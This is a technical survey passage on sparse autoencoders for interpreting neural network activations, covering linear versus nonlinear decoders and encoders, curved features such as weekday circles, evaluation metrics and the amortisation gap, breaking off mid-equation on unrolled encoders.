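# Nonlinear Encoders and Decoders in Sparse Dictionaries and Their Interpretive Costs

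## Linear sparse dictionaries and what linearity provides

A sparse dictionary is a tool for interpreting neural networks. It breaks the vector of numbers at some point in a network's computation into a few parts from a large learned set, in the hope that people can understand each part on its own. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reproduce the internal states of a larger one. Its encoder computes which parts are present and how strongly, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them. In the standard design, the parts are fixed directions and the decoder adds them up, weighted by strength.

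SAEs became a common tool for language models after *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found that the learned features were often easier to describe than the network's neurons. The linear decoder remains the norm, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it in all its SAEs for the Qwen3 language models. Other researchers have replaced the encoder or the decoder with a more powerful nonlinear function, and the resulting loss in interpretability depends on what the linear design provides.

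### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. The activation $x$ is the vector at one layer for one token position. In Pythia-410M, a small open model that Cunningham and colleagues studied, it has 1,024 entries. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that the text is in French.

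A single entry of the vector, or neuron, usually does not stand for one feature. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks trained on artificial data do this when the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present. There can be many such directions because, although a space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes interference, in which the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of others.

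*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two features that share a single number $h$. Each is present independently with probability $p$. The first adds 1 to $h$ when present, and the second subtracts 1. No linear function of $h$ can explain more than half of either feature's variance. When the features are sparse, a readout with a threshold does much better. It takes a positive $h$ as the first feature and a negative $h$ as the second, and it errs only when both are present, because they cancel and leave $h = 0$, as if neither were there. It recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, about 99% when $p = 0.01$.

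### The linear representation hypothesis

A dictionary of directions makes sense only if the network stores its features as directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis. If the features have values $f_1, f_2, \dots$ and directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, it holds that

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i v_i .$$

The features can be complicated functions of the text, and only the step from their values to the activation is linear. Elhage and colleagues argue that this linear format suits neural networks, which consist mostly of linear maps, so a neuron in the next layer needs only one step to pick out a feature stored along a direction.

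Researchers do not agree on exactly what the linear representation hypothesis claims. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes the idea that each feature occupies a one-dimensional direction from the idea that features add and scale, so that two features together are represented by the sum of their separate representations. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, in which only some need to be. There are published counterexamples to the strong version, while the weak version is hard to refute. Whether a model appears to fit the hypothesis also depends on how its features are defined. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers on its activations distinguished black discs from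 white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished "mine" from "yours" with 99% accuracy.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two parts, which correspond to the decoder and encoder of an SAE. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of directions, as a linear decoder assumes. Linear accessibility means that the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector recovers each feature's value to within a small error. A simple encoder assumes this, but it does not follow from linear representation. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, a layer of width on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ is enough when the recovery method is unrestricted. Linear readouts need a width at least on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$. Doubling $k$ thus roughly doubles the width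 needed under unrestricted recovery and comes close to quadrupling it under linear readout. For features that are either on or off, Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function to the readout does not help much.

### The standard sparse autoencoder

The standard SAE consists of two equations:

$$z = \text{sparsify}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d .$$

The encoder applies an affine map to $x$, with matrix $W_e$ and offset $b_e$, and then a sparsifying step that sets most of the results to zero. The resulting vector $z$ has one entry $z_i$ for each latent, or unit of the dictionary, and there are usually many more latents than entries in $x$. The decoder computes the reconstruction $\hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$. Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the atom $d_i$, the fixed vector that latent $i$ contributes, scaled by $z_i$, when it is active. Latents are units of the dictionary,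 not features of the network, so whether a given latent matches a feature has to be tested.

In the original version the sparsifying step is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. With this loss alone, training could lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by making their values tiny and the atoms long. To prevent this, many implementations fix the atoms at length one, while *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each latent's penalty by the length of its atom.

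The L1 penalty penalizes the size of a latent's value as well as its activity, so it pulls every active value towards zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a top-k rule, in which the encoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each activation and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. The JumpReLU step used by He and colleagues instead gives each latent its own learned threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. All of these variants keep the same decoder.

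Such dictionaries can be very large. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, and fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they had stopped activating. Gao and colleagues cut the dead share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4, partly by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder.

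The standard encoder is already nonlinear because of its ReLU or top-k rule. Here, *nonlinear encoder* means an encoder that does more than a single affine map and a sparsifying step, such as a multilayer network or an iterative solver. A *nonlinear decoder* is one whose output is not a weighted sum of fixed atoms.

SAEs use a simple encoder partly for speed. Given the atoms, one could search separately for the best sparse code for each activation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that an SAE replaces that search with one pass and may return a worse code, a loss called the amortisation gap. Bricken and colleagues also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the network itself cannot read. An SAE encoder resembles a layer of the network, so it should be about as good as the network at disentangling superposed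 features. This argument is plausible, but it does not show that the encoder and the network read the same features.

### Three properties of a linear decoder

The reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent. Written out, the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = b_d + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots$$

and each term depends on one latent only. This is additive decomposition. Take a dictionary in two dimensions with atoms $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, no offset, and latent values $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 5$. Latent 1 contributes $(2, 0)$, latent 2 contributes $(3, 4)$, and the reconstruction is $(5, 4)$. Nothing is left over, and nothing counts twice. Now suppose the decoder also added an interaction term, $0.1\,z_1 z_2\,(0, 1)$. The output becomes $(5, 5)$. Switching off latent 1 removes $(2, 1)$, and switching off latent 2 instead removes $(3, 5)$. Together that makes $(5, 6)$, more than there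 was to begin with, because the extra $(0, 1)$ needs both latents and so appears in both accounts.

One can also compute each term's effect on a linear readout separately. A linear readout is the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector $r$, such as the weighted sum a neuron in the next layer computes before its nonlinearity. For the reconstruction, it equals $r \cdot b_d + \sum_i z_i\,(r \cdot d_i)$. With $r = (1, -1)$ in the example above, latent 1 contributes $2$ and latent 2 contributes $-1$, for a total of $1$. Each $r \cdot d_i$ is independent of the input, so one can compute it once from the weights. For the real activation, the sum has one more term, the dot product of $r$ with the reconstruction error. This separation into terms is guaranteed only up to the next nonlinearity, so attributing the model's final output to latents requires further approximations.

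With a linear decoder, raising latent $i$ by $c$ changes the reconstruction by $c\,d_i$, whatever the values of the other latents. In the example, raising $z_1$ by one adds $(1, 0)$ whether $z_2$ is 5 or 0; with the interaction term, it would add $(1, 0.5)$ when $z_2$ is 5 and $(1, 0)$ when $z_2$ is 0. Steering, which means changing an activation during a run to alter the model's behaviour, often relies on this property. An early experiment by Cunningham and colleagues also relied on it. They ran a model on two sentences that differed in one name. For each chosen latent, they multiplied its atom by the difference in the latent's value between the two sentences, and added the result to the activation for the first sentence. Linearity fixes only the direct effect on the activation. Later layers are nonlinear, so the same addition can change the model's behaviour in one context and hardly affect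 it in another.

### Curved features

Some features may not fit on a line. The days of the week, for example, could be seven points evenly spaced around a circle, with day $k$ at $(\cos(2\pi k/7), \sin(2\pi k/7))$ for $k = 0$ to $6$, so that Sunday sits next to Monday. A curved feature is one whose values trace a curve or a curved surface in activation space. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, report such circles in language models, though how to interpret them remains in dispute. They call a circle linear in that it lies in a small flat subspace, here a plane, and nonlinear in that the subspace is not one-dimensional. A two-dimensional feature is not always irreducible in their sense. Latitude and longitude might also fill a plane, but if they vary independently they can be treated as two ordinary features, whereas no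 rotation splits the circle into two features that vary independently.

A linear decoder can still reconstruct the circle. Two atoms at right angles would span the plane, but latent values are normally positive or zero, so covering the whole plane takes more than two atoms, and most points need two of them active at once. Engels and colleagues argue that the pressure for sparsity instead leads training to produce many atoms spread across the plane, perhaps one for each day. The reconstruction may then be excellent, but no single latent represents position in the week, and the order of the days can be found only by examining the angles between atoms.

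### Measuring a dictionary

Reconstruction error is the average of $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ over many activations. To make it comparable between models, Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always predicting the mean activation. One minus that ratio is the variance explained, which was at least 65% for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. L0 is the average number of latents active per activation. Reconstruction gets easier as more latents are active, so the two measures should be considered together. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, recommend comparing methods at several values of L0 between 20 and 200. A dictionary can do well on both measures and still be useless. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly, by having an atom for every possible activation, but would reveal no structure.

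Squared error treats all directions alike, whether or not the network makes use of them. Cross-entropy recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions instead. Cross-entropy is the language model's usual loss, and it is lower when the model gives the true next token a higher probability. Let $H_{\text{orig}}$ be the loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ the loss with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, and $H_0$ the loss with zeros in place of $x$. The score is

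$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0} .$$

Zeroing an activation usually wrecks the model, so a dictionary can score high even if its reconstructions make the model much worse. If the loss were 3.0 with the original activations, 3.2 with the reconstructions and 11.0 with zeroing, the score would be 97.5%, although a 0.2 rise in loss is a serious drop in ability for a language model. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%, yet with its reconstructions inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. He and colleagues report the rise in loss itself, which is harder to misread.

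Automated interpretability scoring tests whether a short description captures when a latent is active. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use, a language model sees passages that activate the latent and writes a description. A language model acting as judge then gets the description and 14 unmarked passages, four chosen because they activate the latent and ten drawn at random, and predicts which ones activate it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of passages that the judge gets right, so 12 correct answers give about 0.86. A judge that always answered "inactive" would score around 0.71 for a rarely active latent. Cunningham and colleagues instead had a model predict how strongly the latent activates and took the correlation with the true values. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024)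 reports correlations between automatic and human scores of 0.59 for passage-level detection and 0.69 for "fuzzing", in which the judge checks whether the right tokens are highlighted.

A good score shows that a latent is easy to describe, but not whether the network uses it. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which dictionaries with some weights frozen at or held close to random values scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Differences of a few hundredths between two designs should therefore count for little.

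### Which part to make nonlinear

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) treats the choice of decoder as a hypothesis about how the network builds its activations out of concepts, and the choice of encoder as an assumption about how those concepts appear in activation space. If the features are directions that overlap too much for a simple readout, that is a reason to make the encoder nonlinear but keep the decoder linear. All three properties of the linear decoder still hold, since they don't depend on how the latent values were computed. However, it becomes harder to explain why a latent is active. A standard ReLU latent is active when the activation lies far enough along one direction, but a multilayer encoder has no such rule. There is also more reason to worry that the encoder extracts information that the network itself cannot.

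If features are curved or combine non-additively, there is reason to use a nonlinear decoder, and its form determines which benefits of linearity it gives up. A decoder could give each latent its own curve, $\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i g_i(z_i)$, so that one latent moves the reconstruction around the circle of weekdays. The reconstruction is still a sum with one term per latent, and each term still has a separate effect on a linear readout. But the direction in which a fixed-size step in $z_i$ moves the reconstruction now depends on the starting value of $z_i$. If the decoder mixes latents, as a general neural network does, the reconstruction no longer separates into one term per latent, and a latent's contribution depends on which others are active.

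## Deciding whether the activations need a nonlinear dictionary

A curved feature does not by itself require a nonlinear decoder. Every curve in activation space lies in some flat subspace, and a linear dictionary with enough atoms to span that subspace can reconstruct the curve exactly. Curvature does increase either the number of latents that must be active at once or the number of atoms needed to keep that number low. The size of the increase depends on the curve and can be calculated exactly for a circle.

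### A circle with linear and curved decoders

Suppose a feature's values form a circle of radius one, so that $x = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ with every angle $\theta$ equally likely. The four atoms $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, with nonnegative latent values, can reconstruct every point exactly using at most two active latents. For example, at $\theta = 120°$ the activation is $(-0.5, 0.87)$, so the second atom gets the value 0.5, the third gets 0.87, and the other two stay off. A standard encoder can compute these values, since each is the ReLU of plus or minus one coordinate.

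Now allow only one active latent, chosen from $N$ atoms of length one at equal angles. If the nearest atom lies at an angle $\varphi$ from $x$, the best latent value is $\cos\varphi$ and the squared error is $\sin^2\varphi$. The angle $\varphi$ ranges evenly from $-\pi/N$ to $\pi/N$, so the mean squared error is

$$\frac{N}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/N}^{\pi/N} \sin^2\varphi \, d\varphi \;=\; \frac12 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/N)}{4\pi/N} .$$

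This is also the share of variance left unexplained, because $x$ has mean zero and length one. It is 6.4% for $N = 7$ and 2.3% for $N = 12$. For large $N$ it is roughly $3.3/N^2$, so an error below 1% requires 19 atoms and an error below 0.1% requires 58.

A single latent that holds the angle $\theta$ gives exact reconstruction if the decoder maps $\theta$ to $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. This uses one fewer active latent than the four-atom dictionary. However, the encoder must also become nonlinear, because an affine map followed by a threshold can't compute an angle. The angle also has to jump somewhere, for instance from $2\pi$ back to 0, so two almost identical activations on either side of the jump get very different latent values. If the radius varies between inputs, a second latent has to encode it, and the dictionary then uses as many active latents as the four-atom one.

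Training does not necessarily find the four-atom solution. With $N$ evenly spaced atoms and the two nearest ones active, the reconstruction is exact for any $N \geq 4$, and the latent values sum to $\tan(\pi/N)/(\pi/N)$ on average. This average is 1.27 for four atoms and 1.02 for twelve, so the L1 penalty is about 20% lower for the twelve-atom dictionary. A linear SAE may therefore use many atoms on a circle only because doing so lowers the L1 penalty.

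### Curves that span many dimensions

The cost of linearity grows when a curve bends through more dimensions. Consider

$$\gamma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta, \dots, \cos m\theta, \sin m\theta).$$

The single number $\theta$ still determines the point $\gamma(\theta)$, but the curve now spans $2m$ dimensions (the circle is the case $m = 1$). A flat subspace with fewer than $2m$ dimensions meets the curve in at most $2m$ points, because a linear condition on $\gamma(\theta)$ is a trigonometric equation of degree $m$, which has at most $2m$ solutions per turn. A finite dictionary with fewer than $2m$ active latents has only finitely many such subspaces, so it can reconstruct only finitely many points on the curve exactly. Exact linear reconstruction therefore takes $2m$ active latents, while a curved decoder needs one.

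Approximating the curve also takes more atoms. If one latent is active at a time and the $N$ atoms sit at equal steps of $\theta$ along the curve, the error for large $N$ is about $(m+1)(2m+1)/6$ times the error for the circle. For $m = 5$ that factor is 11, and an error below 1% takes about 60 atoms instead of 19.

This curve is an extreme case because it spreads its variance evenly over all $2m$ dimensions. Real features may occupy far fewer. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (*Structuring Sparsity*, 2026) found that the concepts they recovered from DINOv3, an image model, typically had two to four dimensions. At that size, a curved latent saves only one to three active latents per concept, a modest benefit for giving up a fixed direction.

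### Circles in language models

Engels and colleagues found their circles with ordinary linear SAEs. They clustered atoms by cosine similarity, then rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time and inspected them. This produced circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. They used two tests to judge whether a two-dimensional cloud of points was irreducible. The first measures the mutual information between the two axes as they are rotated; if some rotation brings it near zero, the cloud is just two independent features. The second searches for a narrow band that contains many of the points, a sign of features that do not occur together. The weekday cloud looked less reducible than typical clusters on both tests. Engels and colleagues also changed the circular part of the activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the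 models did arithmetic with days and months, and concluded that the models use the circles to compute.

A circle of months can also arise from separate one-dimensional features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes an autoencoder that takes a list of 10,000 words, each marked as present or absent in a stretch of Wikipedia text, and compresses it into a smaller vector. Each word is a separate one-dimensional feature. January appears more often with February and December than with August, and the autoencoder places correlated words so that they help to reconstruct one another. When the smaller vector had 1,000 dimensions, the twelve month directions formed a circle, as did the month columns of the raw data. A linear decoder recovered the presence of each month with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

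The same paper contrasts such *presence-coding* features with *value-coding* ones, which are quantities that a linear readout can recover. Its example is a small network trained to give the compass direction from one US city to another. The network learned a map, even though no two cities were correlated in the training data. Keeping only the directions that encoded the coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those directions lowered it to 22%. The researchers suggest checking whether an arrangement matches patterns of co-occurrence in the data. If it does, one atom per month may be the right description; otherwise, the coordinates are the better unit, and a linear decoder can handle those too. This check is less decisive for the weekdays in a language model, because the days are correlated in text and a model could learn to compute with an arrangement that began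 as a by-product of those correlations.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B represents anything between the days of the week. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the model's seven average weekday activations and moved activations along it at constant speed. At layer 2, this changed the model's behaviour in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. At layer 28, close to the output, the effect was smoother, so they argue that smooth responses to late interventions are weak evidence of a continuous feature.

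Gupta and colleagues then looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days. They reproduced a shift reported by Engels and colleagues, in which "early" and "late" move a day towards its neighbours. The shift was at most 6.3° for clock times, compared with 44° to 60° between adjacent days, and phrases like "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along a direction outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps either. It mostly moved the activation towards the centre while leaving it close to one of the two days. In natural text, the points for each day looked widely scattered, mostly because context shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, seven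 clusters remained.

The 6.4% error for seven atoms in the circle calculation assumes that activations fill the circle. If they sit at seven points, seven atoms pointing at those points reconstruct each activation exactly with one active latent. A standard latent can also represent the shortening under uncertainty, because its direction is fixed but its strength varies. Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity to small changes may not be a reliable sign of a genuine state, and that the model's weekday output tokens account for part of the stepwise pattern. They also note that weekdays are already a discrete concept, so colour or temperature could behave differently.

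Character counting provides a better candidate for a curve that a model actually uses. To break lines in fixed-width text, a language model has to track the length of the current line, although its tokens vary in length. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count on low-dimensional curved manifolds (smooth curves, surfaces or their higher-dimensional equivalents). The model adds up token lengths to get a position on the curve, and attention heads then "twist" the curve as part of the calculation. This is stronger evidence than a circle in a plot, because the researchers traced a computation that uses the geometry.

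But families of sparse latents also cover this curve, with each latent responding to a range of counts, much like place cells in an animal's brain respond to particular locations. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar hill-shaped responses in open models, and that automatic descriptions of the latents often miss their role in counting. A linear dictionary can therefore capture the curve, but someone who inspects the latents one at a time may not notice it.

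### How linear SAEs cover a curved feature

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied this fragmentation systematically. It distinguishes the number of parameters needed to specify a point on a manifold from the number of dimensions the manifold spans. A circle has one parameter and two dimensions, a helix has one and three, and the paper's version of a torus has two and four. An SAE *captures* a manifold if a fixed group of atoms, no larger than the number of dimensions, reconstructs every point on it. Two atoms can capture a circle if an offset keeps their latent values from going negative. In *shattering*, each atom covers its own stretch of the manifold and the atoms are rarely active together. In *dilution*, several redundant atoms are active at each point, and the set changes gradually along the manifold.

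Low reconstruction error provably implies capture under two conditions. The dictionary must contain a group of $k$ atoms that spans the manifold, and every pair of atoms in the dictionary must have a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$. For a circle, $k = 2$ and the limit is 1/3. Seven evenly spaced atoms exceed this limit, since neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62. The proof also assumes an ideal sparse solver in place of the SAE's encoder, so it shows what a good dictionary permits but doesn't guarantee capture by a trained one.

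In a synthetic test, Bhalla and colleagues placed 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions, added random sets of four together, and trained top-k SAEs with 512 latents on the sums. The SAEs shattered the shapes when few latents were active, came close to capturing them when more were active, and diluted them when still more were active.

On a real model, they trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured a *restricted* $R^2$. For each manifold, such as temperature or years, they selected latents one at a time by how much of the remaining variance each explained, masked all the others, and measured how well the selected latents rebuilt the manifold. The score kept rising well after the number of selected latents passed the number of dimensions the manifold spans, so the SAEs were in the dilution regime. On the manifold of years, some latents tracked the last digit, becoming active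 every ten years, and others tracked the decade.

Dilution makes curved features hard to find after training. Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to group latents that belong to the same manifold. Cosine similarity between atoms, which Engels and colleagues had used for clustering, did not separate colours, days and temperature. Patterns of joint activity worked better, especially after a statistical model had removed the effects of each latent's overall frequency and of indirect correlations. Bhalla and colleagues still call grouping after training a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

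These results don't show that a linear decoder cannot represent the manifolds. The SAEs in the study explained around 85% or more of the variance, and Bhalla and colleagues say that good reconstruction preserves the geometry. The problem is that training spreads the geometry over latents, and curvature is not the only reason. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* traces fragmentation in image models partly to the loss, which treats neighbouring patches as unrelated. When training encouraged neighbouring patches to share latents, an SAE with a linear decoder recovered concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings.

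Fel and colleagues address the problem more directly by grouping latents into small blocks, with a sparsity rule that switches whole blocks on or off. One version keeps the $k$ blocks whose vectors of latent values are longest. Within an active block the values may take either sign and need not be sparse, so a block of two can cover a circle with two atoms. The decoder still adds up fixed atoms, so its output can be decomposed additively by latent or by block. On synthetic sums of known manifolds, a single block recovered between 93% and 97% of each manifold's variance, compared with about 53% for a top-k SAE. The test favours blocks because Fel and colleagues generated the data from the same model of activations that motivated the design, but it shows that a linear decoder with a better sparsity rule can repair most of the fragmentation when that model holds.

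### Error that a linear map cannot predict

The reconstruction error can also show signs of nonlinearity. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map from the activation $x$ to the SAE's error, $x - \hat{x}$, for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. On held-out activations, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. They call the predicted part linear error and the remainder nonlinear error.

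In middle layers of Gemma 2, with L0 held fixed, wider SAEs had less linear error, but their nonlinear error stayed about the same over several orders of magnitude of width. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat. The nonlinear error also seemed to contain fewer undiscovered directions. A new SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both kinds of error harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

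The nonlinear error might arise because the encoder chooses poor codes for good atoms. To check, Engels, Smith and Tegmark froze the atoms and ran gradient pursuit, a greedy search for a better code with the same number of active latents. This reduced total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error, so poor encoding does not explain most of it. A linear map from the SAE outputs of earlier parts of the network did somewhat better, predicting 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error.

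"Nonlinear error" means error that cannot be predicted linearly from $x$, so the remaining floor may not be the amount that a nonlinear decoder could recover. In the circle example with seven atoms and one active latent, the error jumps each time the nearest atom changes, and its best linear prediction is $0.064\,x$. That prediction accounts for 6.4% of the error's variance, so the other 93.6% counts as nonlinear, yet a linear decoder with two active latents removes all of the error. A wider dictionary would also shrink the error in the circle, so a floor that stays flat as width grows must have some further cause. Possible causes include curved features that span many dimensions, dense noise, and interactions between features, but the measurement does not distinguish between them.

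### A procedure

A more flexible decoder usually reconstructs activations better, so a lower error from a nonlinear dictionary is weak evidence that the activations need one until the linear alternatives have been tested fairly. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work.

1. Train linear SAEs at several widths and several values of $k$, and make sure that dead latents are not the bottleneck. If the error keeps falling with width at a fixed $k$, use a wider dictionary. If it barely responds to width but drops quickly as $k$ rises, the dictionary needs more active latents.

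2. Freeze the atoms and solve for better codes on a sample of activations. A large drop in error is a reason to improve the encoder and keep the linear decoder.

3. Fit a linear map from $x$ to the remaining error. If it predicts much of the error on held-out activations, some linear directions are missing, and more latents or a small dense linear component could supply them. A large unpredictable part justifies further investigation but does not identify its cause.

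4. Choose a few concepts with ordered values and collect activations for every value in the same set of contexts. Subtract each context's mean, then count the dimensions that hold most of the remaining variance. The restricted $R^2$ shows how many atoms the linear SAE spends on the same concept. Next, see whether natural inputs land between the known values, and whether moving an activation there at an early layer changes behaviour gradually. Separate clusters favour ordinary latents, one per value. A continuous shape in two to four dimensions favours grouped latents, particularly if the SAE spends far more atoms on it than it has dimensions.

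5. Train a dictionary with grouped latents and compare it with the nonlinear candidate at the same number of nonzero latent values. An active block of four counts as four. The case for a curved decoder is strongest when one or two parameters describe the shape, the shape spans many dimensions, and the grouped dictionary needs most of those dimensions to rebuild it.

These results can justify giving a latent its own curve, but they give no reason to let the decoder mix latents. For that, look at pairs of concepts $A$ and $B$. Collect matched activations with both concepts, with each alone and with neither, and compute

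$$x_{AB} - x_A - x_B + x_0 .$$

If the two concepts simply add, the difference vector is close to zero. A consistent nonzero difference can still have a linear explanation, because the network may represent the combination as its own feature, which one extra atom would capture. For example, it may have a single feature for "hot dog". An interaction term is the better description when the difference grows and shrinks with the strengths of both concepts, or when so many pairs show a difference that a separate atom for each would be impractical.

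## Making the encoder nonlinear and keeping the decoder linear

If better codes for the same atoms clearly lower a dictionary's error, the encoder is the source of that error and the decoder can stay linear. A standard encoder computes each latent's value from one affine map of the activation. When atoms overlap, each active latent also shifts the values computed for latents with overlapping atoms, and a single affine map cannot fully correct for this.

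### Why a single affine map falls short

Take three atoms of length one in a plane, at 120° to one another:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Latent values are non-negative, and at most two latents are active. The atoms cut the plane into three wedges, so each activation $x = (x_1, x_2)$ has exactly one correct code. In the wedge between atoms 1 and 2, solving $x = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2$ gives $z_1 = x_1 + x_2/\sqrt3$. In the wedge between atoms 1 and 3, the correct value is $z_1 = x_1 - x_2/\sqrt3$. Latent 1 is active throughout both wedges, and a ReLU encoder computes an active latent's value with a single affine map, which cannot equal both functions. A top-k rule doesn't help, because it changes which latents stay active without changing their values.

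For example, the activation $2d_1 + d_2 = (1.5, 0.87)$ has the code $(2, 1, 0)$. An encoder that takes the dot product of the activation with each atom gets $1.5$, $0$ and $-1.5$. After the ReLU, latent 1 is $1.5$ instead of $2$, and latent 2 is $0$ instead of $1$ because atom 1 points partly away from atom 2 and its contribution to the dot product cancels atom 2's. Other weights could get this activation right, but they would fail on others.

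O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the problem is general. Suppose a linear map sends codes with $N$ entries, at most $K \geq 2$ of them nonzero, into $M < N$ dimensions. If $M$ is at least $K \log(N/K)$ and the map roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors, compressed sensing theory guarantees that an ideal solver can recover every code, up to signs. An encoder made of one affine map and a ReLU cannot recover them all, so it must have an amortisation gap.

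The proof starts with $N$ codes, one for each latent, that each have a single nonzero entry. For each code, the encoder's linear part must give the correct value for the active latent and zero or a negative number for all the others, which the ReLU then sets to zero. When two of these codes are added, their linear outputs add too. Both active latents must still have the correct values, so neither code can contribute a negative number to the other's latent. Every such contribution must therefore be zero. The $N$ codes would then produce $N$ linearly independent outputs, but they all pass through an $M$-dimensional activation, which allows at most $M$. In the example, three independent outputs would have to come from a two-dimensional activation.

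The theorem is a worst-case result about recovering every code exactly. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which one-layer encoders recover most random codes with high probability if training starts close to the true dictionary. The theorem therefore guarantees a gap, but the gap could be small.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, showed a related limit for features that are either on or off and observed with noise. If a feature's atom is neither parallel nor at right angles to some other atom, no function of a single fixed projection of the activation gives the correct probability that the feature is present. This limit applies to JumpReLU encoders but not to top-k encoders, where whether a latent is active also depends on the other latents. A single projection cannot capture "explaining away". A wet lawn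 suggests that the sprinkler was on, but less so if the roof is wet too, because rain would explain both. Similarly, an activation that points partly along an atom is weaker evidence for that latent if other active latents already account for it.

### Four stronger encoders

A *multilayer encoder* puts one or more hidden layers before the sparsifying step. In the three-atom example, one hidden layer is enough, because

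$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}\left(x_1 + |x_2|/\sqrt3\right)$$

is correct in all three wedges, and two hidden units can supply $|x_2|$ as $\text{ReLU}(x_2) + \text{ReLU}(-x_2)$. For the activation $(1.5, 0.87)$ it gives $1.5 + 0.5 = 2$, as it should. With thousands of atoms, there are far too many combinations for a hidden layer to treat each one exactly, so training has to find an approximation.

An *unrolled encoder* imitates a few steps of an iterative solver. One such solver, with the decoder offset left out, repeats the update

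$$z \leftarrow \text{ReLU}\left(z + W_d^\top (x - W_d z)\right).$$

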